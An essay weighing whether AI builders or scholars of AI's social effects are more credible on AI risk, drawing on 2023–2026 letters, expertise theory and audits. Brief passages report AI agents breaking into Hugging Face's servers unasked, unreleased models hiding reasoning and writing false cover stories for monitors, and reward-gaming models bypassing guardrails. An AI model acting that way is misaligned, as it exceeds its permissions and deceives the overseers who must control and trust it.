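# Whose Warnings About AI Are Credible: Those of Its Builders or of Researchers Who Study Its Effects?

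## What is the dispute over who may speak about AI risk?

Public warnings about artificial intelligence come from people who build AI systems, people who used to build them, and scholars who study how the systems affect workers, artists, migrants and others outside the companies. These speakers disagree about the dangers and about who is qualified to describe them. Some critics suspect that company executives use warnings to promote their products, while others complain that the scholars dismiss technical progress without engaging with it. Most listeners cannot check the warnings themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust the speaker.

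The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and warned that AI companies "are gambling with our lives", Hajdari (2026) reported. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people then learned that leading AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Heads of other large AI companies supported him, Gibson reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

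Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that much of the industry runs on, disagreed and called the worries "made up", according to Martindale's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (2026). Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who has spent years investigating the harms of AI systems, also rejected the talk of extinction on 1 October, but for very different reasons. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she treated it as a distraction from "faulty, unreliable systems" and as a case of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own ends.

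### From the pause letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, and Norbert Wiener, another mathematician, gave a similar warning within the decade, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). The current dispute over who should give such warnings took shape in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause. The letter received 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

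The letter's drafters cited, among other works, a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models that Gebru had written with the linguist Emily Bender and two others. Within days, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), by Gebru, Bender and colleagues, objected that a focus on imagined "powerful digital minds" was drawing attention away from existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers, mass data theft and the concentration of power in a few firms. The letter's signers had said that unelected tech leaders must not make decisions about AI. Gebru and her co-authors agreed, and added that academics "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley" should not make them either. They wanted the people most affected by AI systems to be heard, including migrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering the outputs of generative systems,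 artists and gig workers.

On 30 May 2023 a second nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement whose signers included the heads of major AI laboratories. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside the dangers of pandemics and nuclear war. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) first listed eminent scientists, led by Bengio and his fellow Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and laboratory heads, including Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Amodei signed too. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 names. IT Brew (2023) noted the conspicuous absence of Yann LeCun, another Turing laureate, who then led AI research at Meta. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who specialises in AI, wrote in Undark that it was fair to ask "why Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork".

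In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than it had in 2023 and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. That statement has more than 134,000 signatures. The text that set up the events of September 2026 was much milder and came from inside the companies. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026); the count later rose to 1,171. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but it did not ask anyone to slow down. It argued that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and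 that no company or country wants to slow down alone. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it.

Six weeks later Amodei asked for the slowdown itself. He still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense, because models then could not act coherently in the world and nobody would have learned much from the extra months. He wanted a slowdown in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and because a group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents that summer, though ABC7 reports that some observers pointed to safeguards that people had switched off in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

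### Builders, former builders and impact scholars

Most of the arguments in this dispute come from three groups. Builders currently work on developing AI systems, in any role from research engineer to chief executive. They include Amodei, Altman, Huang and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Huang fits the definition a little loosely, since Nvidia's main product is hardware. Former builders helped to develop AI and have since retired, resigned or lost their jobs. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, is the most famous of them, and Coxon was the most discussed for some weeks. Impact scholars study AI's effects on people and institutions, whether as economists, sociologists, ethicists, lawyers or auditors of deployed systems. Gebru, Bender and Calo are in this group.

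Some researchers who study AI's social harms have also worked at AI companies. Gebru co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020, when she refused a demand to take her name off the paper that the pause letter later cited; she says Google fired her and Google says she resigned, according to Time. Margaret Mitchell, one of her co-authors, used to oversee ethical AI research at Google and by 2023 was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

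AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could fail or escape control, fit the scheme worst of all. Many work for the companies that build AI. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which is research on making models pursue the goals people intend, and Anca Dragan is a vice president for safety and alignment at Google. Others have resigned or work at outside organisations that test the companies' models. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, announced in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In the same announcement, he said he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Someone who trusts outsiders but distrusts company staff would have to stop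 trusting Christiano when he took the job, even though what he knew had not changed.

People in the same group also differ in what they fear. Here, "alarmed" means seriously worried about existential risk, which is human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Among builders, Amodei is alarmed and Huang is not, and in 2023 Altman signed the extinction statement while LeCun declined to. Hinton and Coxon are alarmed former builders. Gebru, who also left a large AI company, is not alarmed in this narrow sense, though she is angry about nearly everything else the industry does. Impact scholars are divided too, and ethicists, legal scholars, economists and political scientists were among the signers of the extinction statement, which Calo criticised. The pause letter cited a 2021 survey of the social harms of language models by Laura Weidinger, a Google scientist,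 alongside Gebru's paper. In 2026 Weidinger signed *Pacing the Frontier*. She made a conditional argument in her comment there, that if AI will transform society as much as electricity did, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) argues against the way commentators often divide this debate into two camps, "AI ethics", worried about present harms, and "AI safety", worried about future catastrophe. It argues that the camps overlap, disagree internally and support many of the same policies, and that both believe technology companies do not usually take responsibility seriously. The paper does find a basic difference in how likely people think it is that AI will get out of control. Much of the remaining disagreement follows from this, including how urgent the matter seems, where money should go and whether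 the other side is arguing in good faith.

### Competence and sincerity

That last item mixes up competence, which is how likely the speaker is to be right about the matter in question, with sincerity, which is whether the speaker believes what they say. The two are better kept apart, because an honest person can be badly mistaken, and an executive who exaggerates for money may turn out to have described the danger correctly.

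In 2023, Calo treated the sincerity of people warning about AI and the size of the risk as separate questions. He knew many signers of the extinction statement, counted some as mentors and friends, and thought most of them were genuinely concerned, but he also thought the risk was low. The 2026 argument over Coxon separated these questions less clearly. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) quotes Elon Musk, who runs an AI company himself, calling the affair a "psy op". It also quotes a researcher who suspected that a well-funded campaign had promoted the post. If that suspicion is correct, the public would learn something about the campaigners' motives, and perhaps about Coxon's, but almost nothing about whether AI can escape control.

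The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), handled the same case with more care, though he is dismissive of predictions of extinction. Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years in total, so Marcus accepted him as a witness to what people at those companies think. Hubinger soon corroborated Coxon's account, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and putting the chance above 10 percent within a decade. His statement is good evidence of sincerity, since he still worked at Anthropic and was publicly conceding that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. It is much weaker evidence that 10 percent is about right. Marcus saw less reason to trust these researchers' knowledge of how the world works outside their technical field, and he complained that none of them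 had explained in detail how a superintelligent machine would get from having a motive to killing everyone.

The two questions affect each other in practice, which helps explain why the dispute turns personal so quickly. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible, but can see that the person warning of it is clever and well informed, has to find some reason for the warning, and bad faith is the easiest one to find. People who think the danger is obvious are similarly tempted to suspect bad faith when an expert denies it.

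### Four claims inside one warning

Marcus's remark that Coxon could speak to some things and not to others applies to nearly every warning about AI, because a typical warning makes several claims that require different kinds of knowledge. These claims concern what AI systems can do, whether people can control them, what society will suffer, and what anyone should do about it. One sentence in Amodei's September essay makes all four kinds of claim. It is about a "swarm" of AI agents that he fears could exist within six to twelve months, as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face but more capable.

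| Claim | Amodei's words | Knowledge that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| What systems can do | "such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet" | Tests of current and unreleased models; the recent rate of improvement |
| Whether people can control them | "if AI becomes more powerful without" guardrails | Records of how agents have behaved; the success or failure of methods for restraining them |
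| What society will suffer | "potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" | How far hospitals, banks and ports depend on the network, and how fast they recover |
| What should be done | the guardrails are "necessary" | Law, politics and diplomacy, and a judgement about whose interests count |

Amodei makes his fourth claim in a single adjective and spends the rest of the essay explaining it. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

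Amodei is about as well placed as anyone to make the first claim. Anthropic's staff can test models that the public has never seen, and they know how much better each one is than the last. Even so, the claim is a forecast, and testing today's models gives only limited evidence about next year's. The third claim depends on knowledge that training language models doesn't teach, such as how long a hospital can run on paper records, whether network operators could isolate the infected machines in an afternoon, and who ends up paying when a payment system stops for a week. The people who know these things study infrastructure, past cyberattacks and the economics of disasters. Amodei may have consulted them. But his skill at building models doesn't support the figure of hundreds of billions of dollars, and a listener who believes it because he was right about capabilities is treating his authority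 on one subject as authority on another.

Impact scholars can also step outside their expertise when they make claims about the technology itself. Calo wrote in 2023 that there was no obvious path from models that predict the next word to an AI that could evade every effort to contain it. His description of the models of that year agrees with Amodei's. The rest of his statement is a judgement about where the technology could go and whether engineers could restrain it. It therefore belongs to the first two claims, and a law professor's knowledge of surveillance, discrimination or liability gives it no special weight.

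People can reject one claim in a warning about AI and still accept others. Gebru and her co-authors thought the pause letter's account of "digital minds" was fantasy, but they endorsed several of its recommendations, including systems for distinguishing real from synthetic media, which they had proposed two years earlier.

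## What does building AI teach about its effects on society?

People who want the public to listen to builders usually argue that builders are closest to the technology. Builders work with systems that nobody else can use yet, know how engineers train those systems and how the systems go wrong, and notice changes in the technology months before customers do. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues write in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that, being "closer to the technology itself", AI researchers are well placed to point out new risks. They wrote this to explain why their survey of 524 researchers mattered. But the survey measured what the researchers thought, not how often they had spotted a risk before anyone else, so the value of closeness was an assumption that still needs an argument.

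### The argument from inside access

The premise about unreleased systems is the strongest part of the builders' case. In a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how likely various harms are.

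In November 2026, for example, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release their strongest internal models. The sources said that these models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Nobody can learn this by using ChatGPT or Claude, because customers have weaker models, and a scholar could not work it out from history or sociology.

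The report is limited as evidence because its sources are anonymous, some of them work outside the two companies, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. Still, neither company disputed the account in the replies Mills reports. Outsiders can also check part of the story. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and any competent mathematician can read a proof. But outsiders mostly have to rely on a company or its employees to learn how an unreleased model behaves in the company's own tests.

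But a company can give access to people who do not build AI. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models independently, reviewed the risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. METR noted that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, some of which Anthropic had already shared with it in the course of other work. METR has since published its own assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. Access also varies within a company. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. If they are right, an outside evaluator may sometimes know more about a model than the chief executive who warns the public about it.

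Knowledge of how models are trained and how they fail is harder to share. Mills describes the main example, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, with rewards for passing tests. More capable models get better at gaming the rewards, and may bypass a safety guardrail if cheating earns a higher score. People who have trained models this way know that an excellent result can be a sign of cheating and have some idea where to look for it, while an outsider could read the same logs and miss it.

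The skill people gain from building AI bears directly on whether AI can be controlled. It bears on society only by helping to predict what mistakes a system will make in use. Suppose a welfare office buys a system that has learned to pass its checks without doing the task properly. A builder may well foresee the fault, but someone has to study welfare offices to learn whether the staff would notice it, how long appeals would take and which claimants would go without money in the meantime.

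Builders see change early because they use each model first, but they mostly see changes in their own work, and they may not measure even those very well. Anthropic's February report cited an internal survey of how staff used its models. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. An AI company is also an unusual place from which to observe the future of work, because much of the work there is software and the staff are already willing to try the tools.

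In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued from employment data that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with Amodei's repeated warnings about white-collar jobs. The two men don't strictly contradict each other, because McCrory was describing the past and Amodei was forecasting. But McCrory would have needed the same data if he had worked at a university.

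### The printing-press argument

A forum post, *Against Conflating Expertise*, makes the opposing case by comparing Hinton and LeCun to the best mechanic of Gutenberg's time. The mechanic knew how to build and repair a printing press, but that didn't make him the best person to predict how printing would change the world. The post argues that understanding the implications of AI requires knowledge of subjects such as warfare, game theory, sociology, philosophy, economics and law. It cites a debate between LeCun and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and suggests that people lean towards LeCun because of his technical honours when Harari may be better prepared for the subject.

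A commenter asked whether outsiders with broad knowledge had predicted the consequences of any invention besides the printing press better than its inventors had. The answer was "Every other important technological breakthrough", with the Internet and nuclear weapons as examples. When the commenter doubted this, the reply was that knowing the physics of a nuclear weapon doesn't help anyone understand its implications, and that game theory would be a better background. It added that the English novelist Wilkie Collins was the first to propose mutually assured destruction as a civilising force.

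The commenter made the stronger case. Showing that outsiders predicted better requires predictions that both groups made at the time and a record of what happened. The post's defender offers no such evidence for the Internet and, for nuclear weapons, names only Collins, who died in 1889 and was neither a game theorist nor a physicist. Many novelists have imagined terrible weapons, and readers remember the one who later seemed prescient. Several of the physicists who built the bomb also thought hard about its politics. Even the original example is incomplete, because the post doesn't name any scholar or bishop of the 1450s who foresaw the effects of printing. Perhaps nobody did, in which case everyone was as unqualified as the mechanic to predict them.

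A weaker conclusion still holds, which is that skill at building a machine is not in itself evidence of foresight about society. A Turing Award alone therefore does not support a forecast about jobs or democracy.

The mechanic is also a poor comparison for an AI builder because AI models change every few months. A press in 1460 did roughly what a press had done in 1450, so a scholar could learn most of what mattered about it by watching one for an afternoon. Anyone who predicts the effects of AI in 2028 has to assume something about what models will be able to do by then, and builders are better placed than Harari to judge which assumptions are reasonable, though they could still be wrong. A scholar who studies only the models on sale will tend to describe the effects of a technology that the companies have already replaced.

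### LeCun's advice to ask the economists

LeCun, whom the forum post treats as a mechanic, has himself proposed a similar division of labour. In April 2026, responding to a clip in which Amodei warned of huge job losses, he wrote on X that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing about the effects of technological revolutions on the labour market", according to Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026). He told readers not to listen to Amodei, Altman, Bengio, Hinton "or me" on this topic, but to economists who had spent their careers on it. In his next post, LeCun (2026) wrote that he loved Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but that Hinton understood the labour market even less than Amodei did. He recommended Philippe Aghion, Daron Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson, Andrew McAfee and David Autor.

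It is unusual in this dispute for someone to disqualify himself along with his opponents. But LeCun broke the rule almost at once. In the same series of posts he wrote that technological progress "never causes long-term mass unemployment" and that AI was "just another technological revolution", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dario Is Wrong* records. He also suggested that companies were using AI as a scapegoat for layoffs, and that uncertainty about international trade was probably a much bigger cause. These are claims in labour economics. He compared what a technology executive knows of that subject with what the head of a Formula 1 team knows about thermodynamics. (The comparison may be kinder than he intended, since the head of a racing team employs people who understand thermodynamics, much as Amodei employs McCrory.)

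He did the same in May. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, he repeated that AI's effect on work was a question for economists. He then called the idea that AI would erase 20 percent of jobs "ridiculously stupid". He also said that new technologies have historically taken 15 years to deliver their promised productivity gains, and predicted that everyone would become "a boss" in charge of AI agents.

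In the published interview, LeCun credits no economist with his dismissal of the 20 percent figure or his prediction about bosses. A charitable reader could still take him to be passing on what economists think, since many of them doubt that AI will wipe out large parts of entry-level office work, as Angelo (2026) pointed out in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*. But people who pass on an expert view normally say whose it is and how firmly the experts hold it.

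Even someone who manages to follow the rule faces a problem. LeCun told Axios that there was "nothing qualitatively different" about AI compared with earlier technological revolutions. That claim is partly about economic history and partly about AI. In the past, workers whose jobs disappeared could usually move to tasks that machines couldn't do. If AI came to do nearly all the tasks that anyone would pay a person to do, this record would be a poor guide, and economists can't tell from employment data whether such systems are coming. Someone arguing with LeCun on X made roughly this objection, saying that AI, unlike earlier technologies, could replace human agency.

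LeCun thinks human-level AI is a long way off, and much of his confidence about jobs depends on that opinion. He has the expertise to judge this, but recent evidence counts against his view. In May he described AI tools as "still not very good at reasoning", and by November an unreleased version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

The economists' half of the question matters just as much. Angelo noted that research by Anthropic had found its AI theoretically capable of performing the tasks of many jobs in law, business and finance, while unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 had fallen from 9.2 percent in September 2025 to 6.4 percent in March 2026. Youth unemployment moves for many reasons, so this comparison doesn't show that AI is harmless to young workers, but it does show how wrong someone could be if they inferred job losses directly from what models can do.

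### Contributory and interactional expertise

The forum post and LeCun both treat expertise as something people acquire by working in a field. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, think people can also acquire a kind of expertise by spending a long time in conversation with those who do the work. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they call this interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field's work competently in the practitioners' own terms, and distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. Managers of technical projects, peer reviewers, and sports coaches who never played all rely on interactional expertise.

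Collins acquired his expertise among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of their LIGO project, gives an idea of how much he had learned. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the noise level that LIGO's four-kilometre detectors required, and that their greater length would provide the rest of the sensitivity they needed. Collins, who was not a physicist, found a real gap in this argument when he asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, an optical arrangement that the large detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new arrangement could bring new noise, although he thought that dealing with it would take hard work and that it was not a fundamental obstacle.

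After nearly a decade with the physicists, Collins also passed a test in which judges tried to tell his answers from a physicist's. The organisers banned mathematical questions and edited the dialogues to remove stylistic clues, so passing didn't show that he could do physics. Collins and Evans acknowledge these limits. They also object to "interactional expertise lite", meaning expertise claimed without immersion in the field, and they note that a clear account of a science makes readers feel they understand it when they don't. Many people who comment on AI must have this false sense of understanding about the technology, as must many AI researchers about economics after reading a good popular book on it.

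On this view, a law professor who has never trained a model can become competent to discuss what models do, and Amodei can become competent to discuss labour markets, but neither gains that competence just by succeeding in their own field. Some people, such as Gebru, can do both technical work on AI and research on its social effects.

Collins and Evans suggest that anyone who claims interactional expertise should ask which technical questions they couldn't answer. This test works well for warnings about AI. A builder who forecasts unemployment should be able to explain how economists separate AI's effect on hiring from that of interest rates. An impact scholar who says that models only imitate understanding should be able to explain what experiment would show otherwise.

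People can also be mistaken about which expertise a problem calls for. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, discuss the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in northern England, whose pastures received radioactive fallout from Chernobyl. The problem was how to farm sheep on radioactive pastures, and the farmers knew a good deal about this that government scientists did not. But the scientists took the problem to be the half-lives of isotopes and their interactions with soil and plants, a subject on which the farmers had nothing to add. Collins and his colleagues call excluding the farmers a technical mistake.

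The migrants, gig workers and artists whom Gebru and her co-authors wanted people to hear also know about AI's effects from experience. A courier whose shifts are assigned by an algorithm knows what the algorithm does when couriers fall ill, and how they get round it. Neither Amodei nor a labour economist knows this at first hand. Anyone who defines the subject as what the models can do will leave the courier out and know less about the effects of AI.

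### Epistemic trespassing

LeCun accuses Amodei of what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) defines a trespasser as someone who is competent in one field but passes judgement in another where they are not. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne argues that expertise requires enough evidence to answer a field's questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence, and that someone who realises they lack either should become less confident unless they have a good defence.

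Ballantyne examines three defences a trespasser might offer. The first is that the other field contains nothing relevant, but outsiders are bad at recognising when this is true. The second is that evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the matter, but this makes it hard to explain why the experts still disagree. The third is that the trespasser's skills transfer, which Ballantyne expects to be among the most common defences. It is a natural one for builders, who might argue that someone who can train a frontier model can also learn labour economics.

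Research on learning gives little reason to expect that skill in building AI carries over to judging its effects on society. Skills tend to transfer when the new task closely resembles the old one. In one experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than others when the experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. But children in Brazil who could do sums while selling peanuts in the street couldn't solve similar sums on paper at school. Experts who make judgments outside their field also have no track record there, and they often lack the background knowledge to notice their own mistakes.

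Builders who predict AI's effects on society are trespassing on other fields, but so is almost everyone else who talks about the future of AI. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" if answering it takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. Whether AI will cause mass unemployment is such a question, because the answer depends on computer science, labour economics and how firms adopt new tools. Amodei trespasses when he answers it, and so does an economist who assumes that AI will resemble electricity. The charge of trespassing is therefore no reason to prefer impact scholars to builders in general.

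Ballantyne accepts that people must trespass into other fields to answer most important questions. He concludes that they should perhaps "never trespass alone", and should have someone from the other field test their answers. They can also make their claims conditional by saying what would follow if the other field established a certain fact, as Weidinger did in her comment on *Pacing the Frontier*.

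In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith raises a different objection: the members of a field usually decide who is trespassing, and they can be collectively wrong. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the writer Zeynep Tufekci argued against official guidance on masks, and the epidemiologists later admitted she was right. Smith also cites a study that asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make people more willing to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group produced more novel solutions for the other groups than for its own.

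That study supports using outsiders as a source of ideas. The roofers made suggestions for others to test, and nobody relied on them to say which ones would work. By the same reasoning, builders are worth hearing when they describe how AI could disrupt a labour market in a way economists haven't considered, but it doesn't follow that anyone should trust the percentage they attach to it.

In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley take a position between Smith's and Ballantyne's. They think trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that a justified trespasser needs a sense of how and to whom to defer, which includes taking a field's existing debate very seriously. By this standard, Amodei is not at fault for talking about jobs, but he would be if he ignored what labour economists had found. LeCun would be equally at fault if he told others to listen to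 economists without consulting them himself.

### Building AI and making it safe

Even within computer science, expertise in one subject doesn't guarantee expertise in another. Yampolskiy (2021), who works in AI safety, argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* that most AI researchers are experts in one branch of the subject, such as computer vision, and have no special knowledge of how AI could become dangerous. Similarly, someone who knows everything about cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put a building's emergency exits.

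Yampolskiy directed this at prominent researchers who dismiss the risks, many of whom, he complains, seem unaware of the literature. But it applies equally to builders who are alarmed. An engineer who makes training runs cheaper at Anthropic has no special authority to put the chance of extinction at 10 percent. Hubinger's opinion deserves more attention because his job is alignment research.

Experts on emergency exits can study real fires and find out whether their advice saved lives. AI safety researchers have no such record to study for superintelligence, because nobody has yet controlled a superintelligent system or lost control of one. Smith remarks that chemists can prove their expertise by making useful things happen, while experts in some fields have little to show except one another's approval. AI safety is partly like chemistry, since its researchers can show that they can catch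 a present-day model cheating. But they can't yet show that they know the odds of keeping control of a much stronger model, so their estimates of those odds call for more caution than their findings about current models.

### The four claims in the November warning

The warning that Mills reported contains the same four kinds of claim as Amodei's essay. The employees are the best available witnesses to what the unreleased models can do, and the printing-press argument doesn't weaken that testimony. An outside evaluator with equal access would be just as good, and perhaps more willing to publish an unwelcome result. The employees' forecasts about next year's models also deserve some weight, because they know what their companies are working on.

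The people best placed to judge whether anyone can control the models are those with both access and skill in AI safety, a smaller group than AI employees as a whole. Mills found that some of these insiders consider the problem fixable, while others are unconvinced and want their companies to stop training new models. If people who have seen much the same tests still disagree, the tests alone probably don't settle the question. Outside specialists in computer security could help. Scholars with neither access nor technical skill can ask good questions, but they have little basis for calling the fears imaginary.

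Building AI teaches least about what society would suffer, and the employees are no better placed to judge this than Amodei was with his estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars. To forecast the damage, a builder must supply one part, such as what attackers will be able to do by 2028, and other people must say what would follow from it. Ballantyne's conditional form suits this division because it lets each speaker take responsibility for the part they understand. A builder who makes the whole forecast alone is in Pauling's position, though he may turn out to be right.

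The last claim is about what to do. Mills's sources described a debate about whether the companies should stop releasing their best models and keep them for internal use. Collins and colleagues separate the technical side of such a decision from the political side, which is about preferences and priorities. People earn a hearing on the technical side through relevant expertise or experience, and on the political side by having a stake in the outcome. In a democracy, the political side comes first. Politicians may reject expert advice, but they mustn't misrepresent it.

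The builders can give technical advice on this proposal. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, and a government considering the idea would need to know why. But the proposal would also leave a few companies as the only users of the most capable systems. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much power people are willing to give those companies, and an Anthropic engineer has no more say in that than the courier does.

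## What do scholars of AI's social effects know, and where does it stop?

The courier knows how one app treats couriers in one city. Impact scholars collect and compare many such cases to learn whether the same thing happens elsewhere, and whether the algorithm or a manager's settings cause it. They test systems that companies already sell, talk to people who help make the systems or are affected by their decisions, analyse pay and employment records, and study how earlier technologies spread. Nearly all of this evidence concerns existing systems, which makes it unusually solid for the AI debate but limits what anyone can conclude from it about the next decade.

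### An audit of three face-analysis programs

In an audit, a researcher tests a system on inputs with known right answers and counts its mistakes. The classic example is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, published in 2018. They tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that guessed whether the person in a photograph was a man or a woman.

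Buolamwini and Gebru found that light-skinned people made up about 80 percent of one standard set of test photographs and 86 percent of another, so such programs could do badly on dark-skinned faces and still score well on average. They therefore assembled their own set, with portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers reduced to "lighter" and "darker". They ran the programs on the whole set in the spring of 2017 and counted the errors separately for each combination of sex and skin type.

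Microsoft's program classified 94 percent of the faces correctly. It made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified about one in five darker-skinned women. The other two programs misclassified more than a third of them.

| Program | Errors on lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
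| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The last column comes from August 2018, when Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions of the programs. They also tested two companies that the first audit had left out, and found that Amazon's program misclassified 31 percent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5 percent. These two companies make a rough control group, so the comparison is decent evidence that public criticism pushed the other three to improve.

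Amazon objected that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are. This is true, and *Gender Shades* did not count wrongful arrests or any other effects on people outside the test. But in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial recognition algorithms and found that many of them produced far more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of it to American police.

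Buolamwini and Gebru didn't need the programs' code or training data for any of this. The companies' engineers had both, but either missed the problem or didn't think it was worth publishing. Working closely with the technology doesn't help much in finding such a problem if you don't think to check whose faces are in the test set.

### Workers, pay records and dynamos

The harm a program does depends on whether and how people act on its output, as well as on its accuracy, so some audits study systems in use. Auditors in Chicago and New York, for example, compared the alerts from a gunshot-detection system with what police found when they arrived. In 87 to 91 percent of cases, the police could not confirm a shooting. Some of those alerts may have been for real shots that left no trace, but armed officers were still going to many places where nobody had fired a gun.

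Fieldwork can uncover harms that don't show up in a system's outputs. The show notes to Techtonic's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025), a radio interview with Bender and Hanna, a sociologist, mention the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers lead research into their own workplaces. Data workers label and filter the material that companies use to train models, and some in Kenya, Uganda and India have had to label very disturbing content. They know what to ask, and their colleagues may speak more freely to them than to an outside researcher. But people with bad experiences may be the most likely to take part, so this kind of research is better at showing that a harm exists and how it comes about than how common it is.

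Labour economists measure AI's effects with surveys and administrative records. The same Techtonic show notes cite a news report on a Danish study by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which covered 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces. People who used AI saved an average of 3 percent of their time, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week, and only 3 to 7 percent of the productivity gain went into their pay. An engineer who watches a chatbot write a report in ten seconds could easily expect much larger gains. The news report concluded that AI "isn't even close to coming for everybody's jobs", but the data don't support that as a forecast, because the economists surveyed people using the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and most of the AI agents that now do a day's programming unaided came later.

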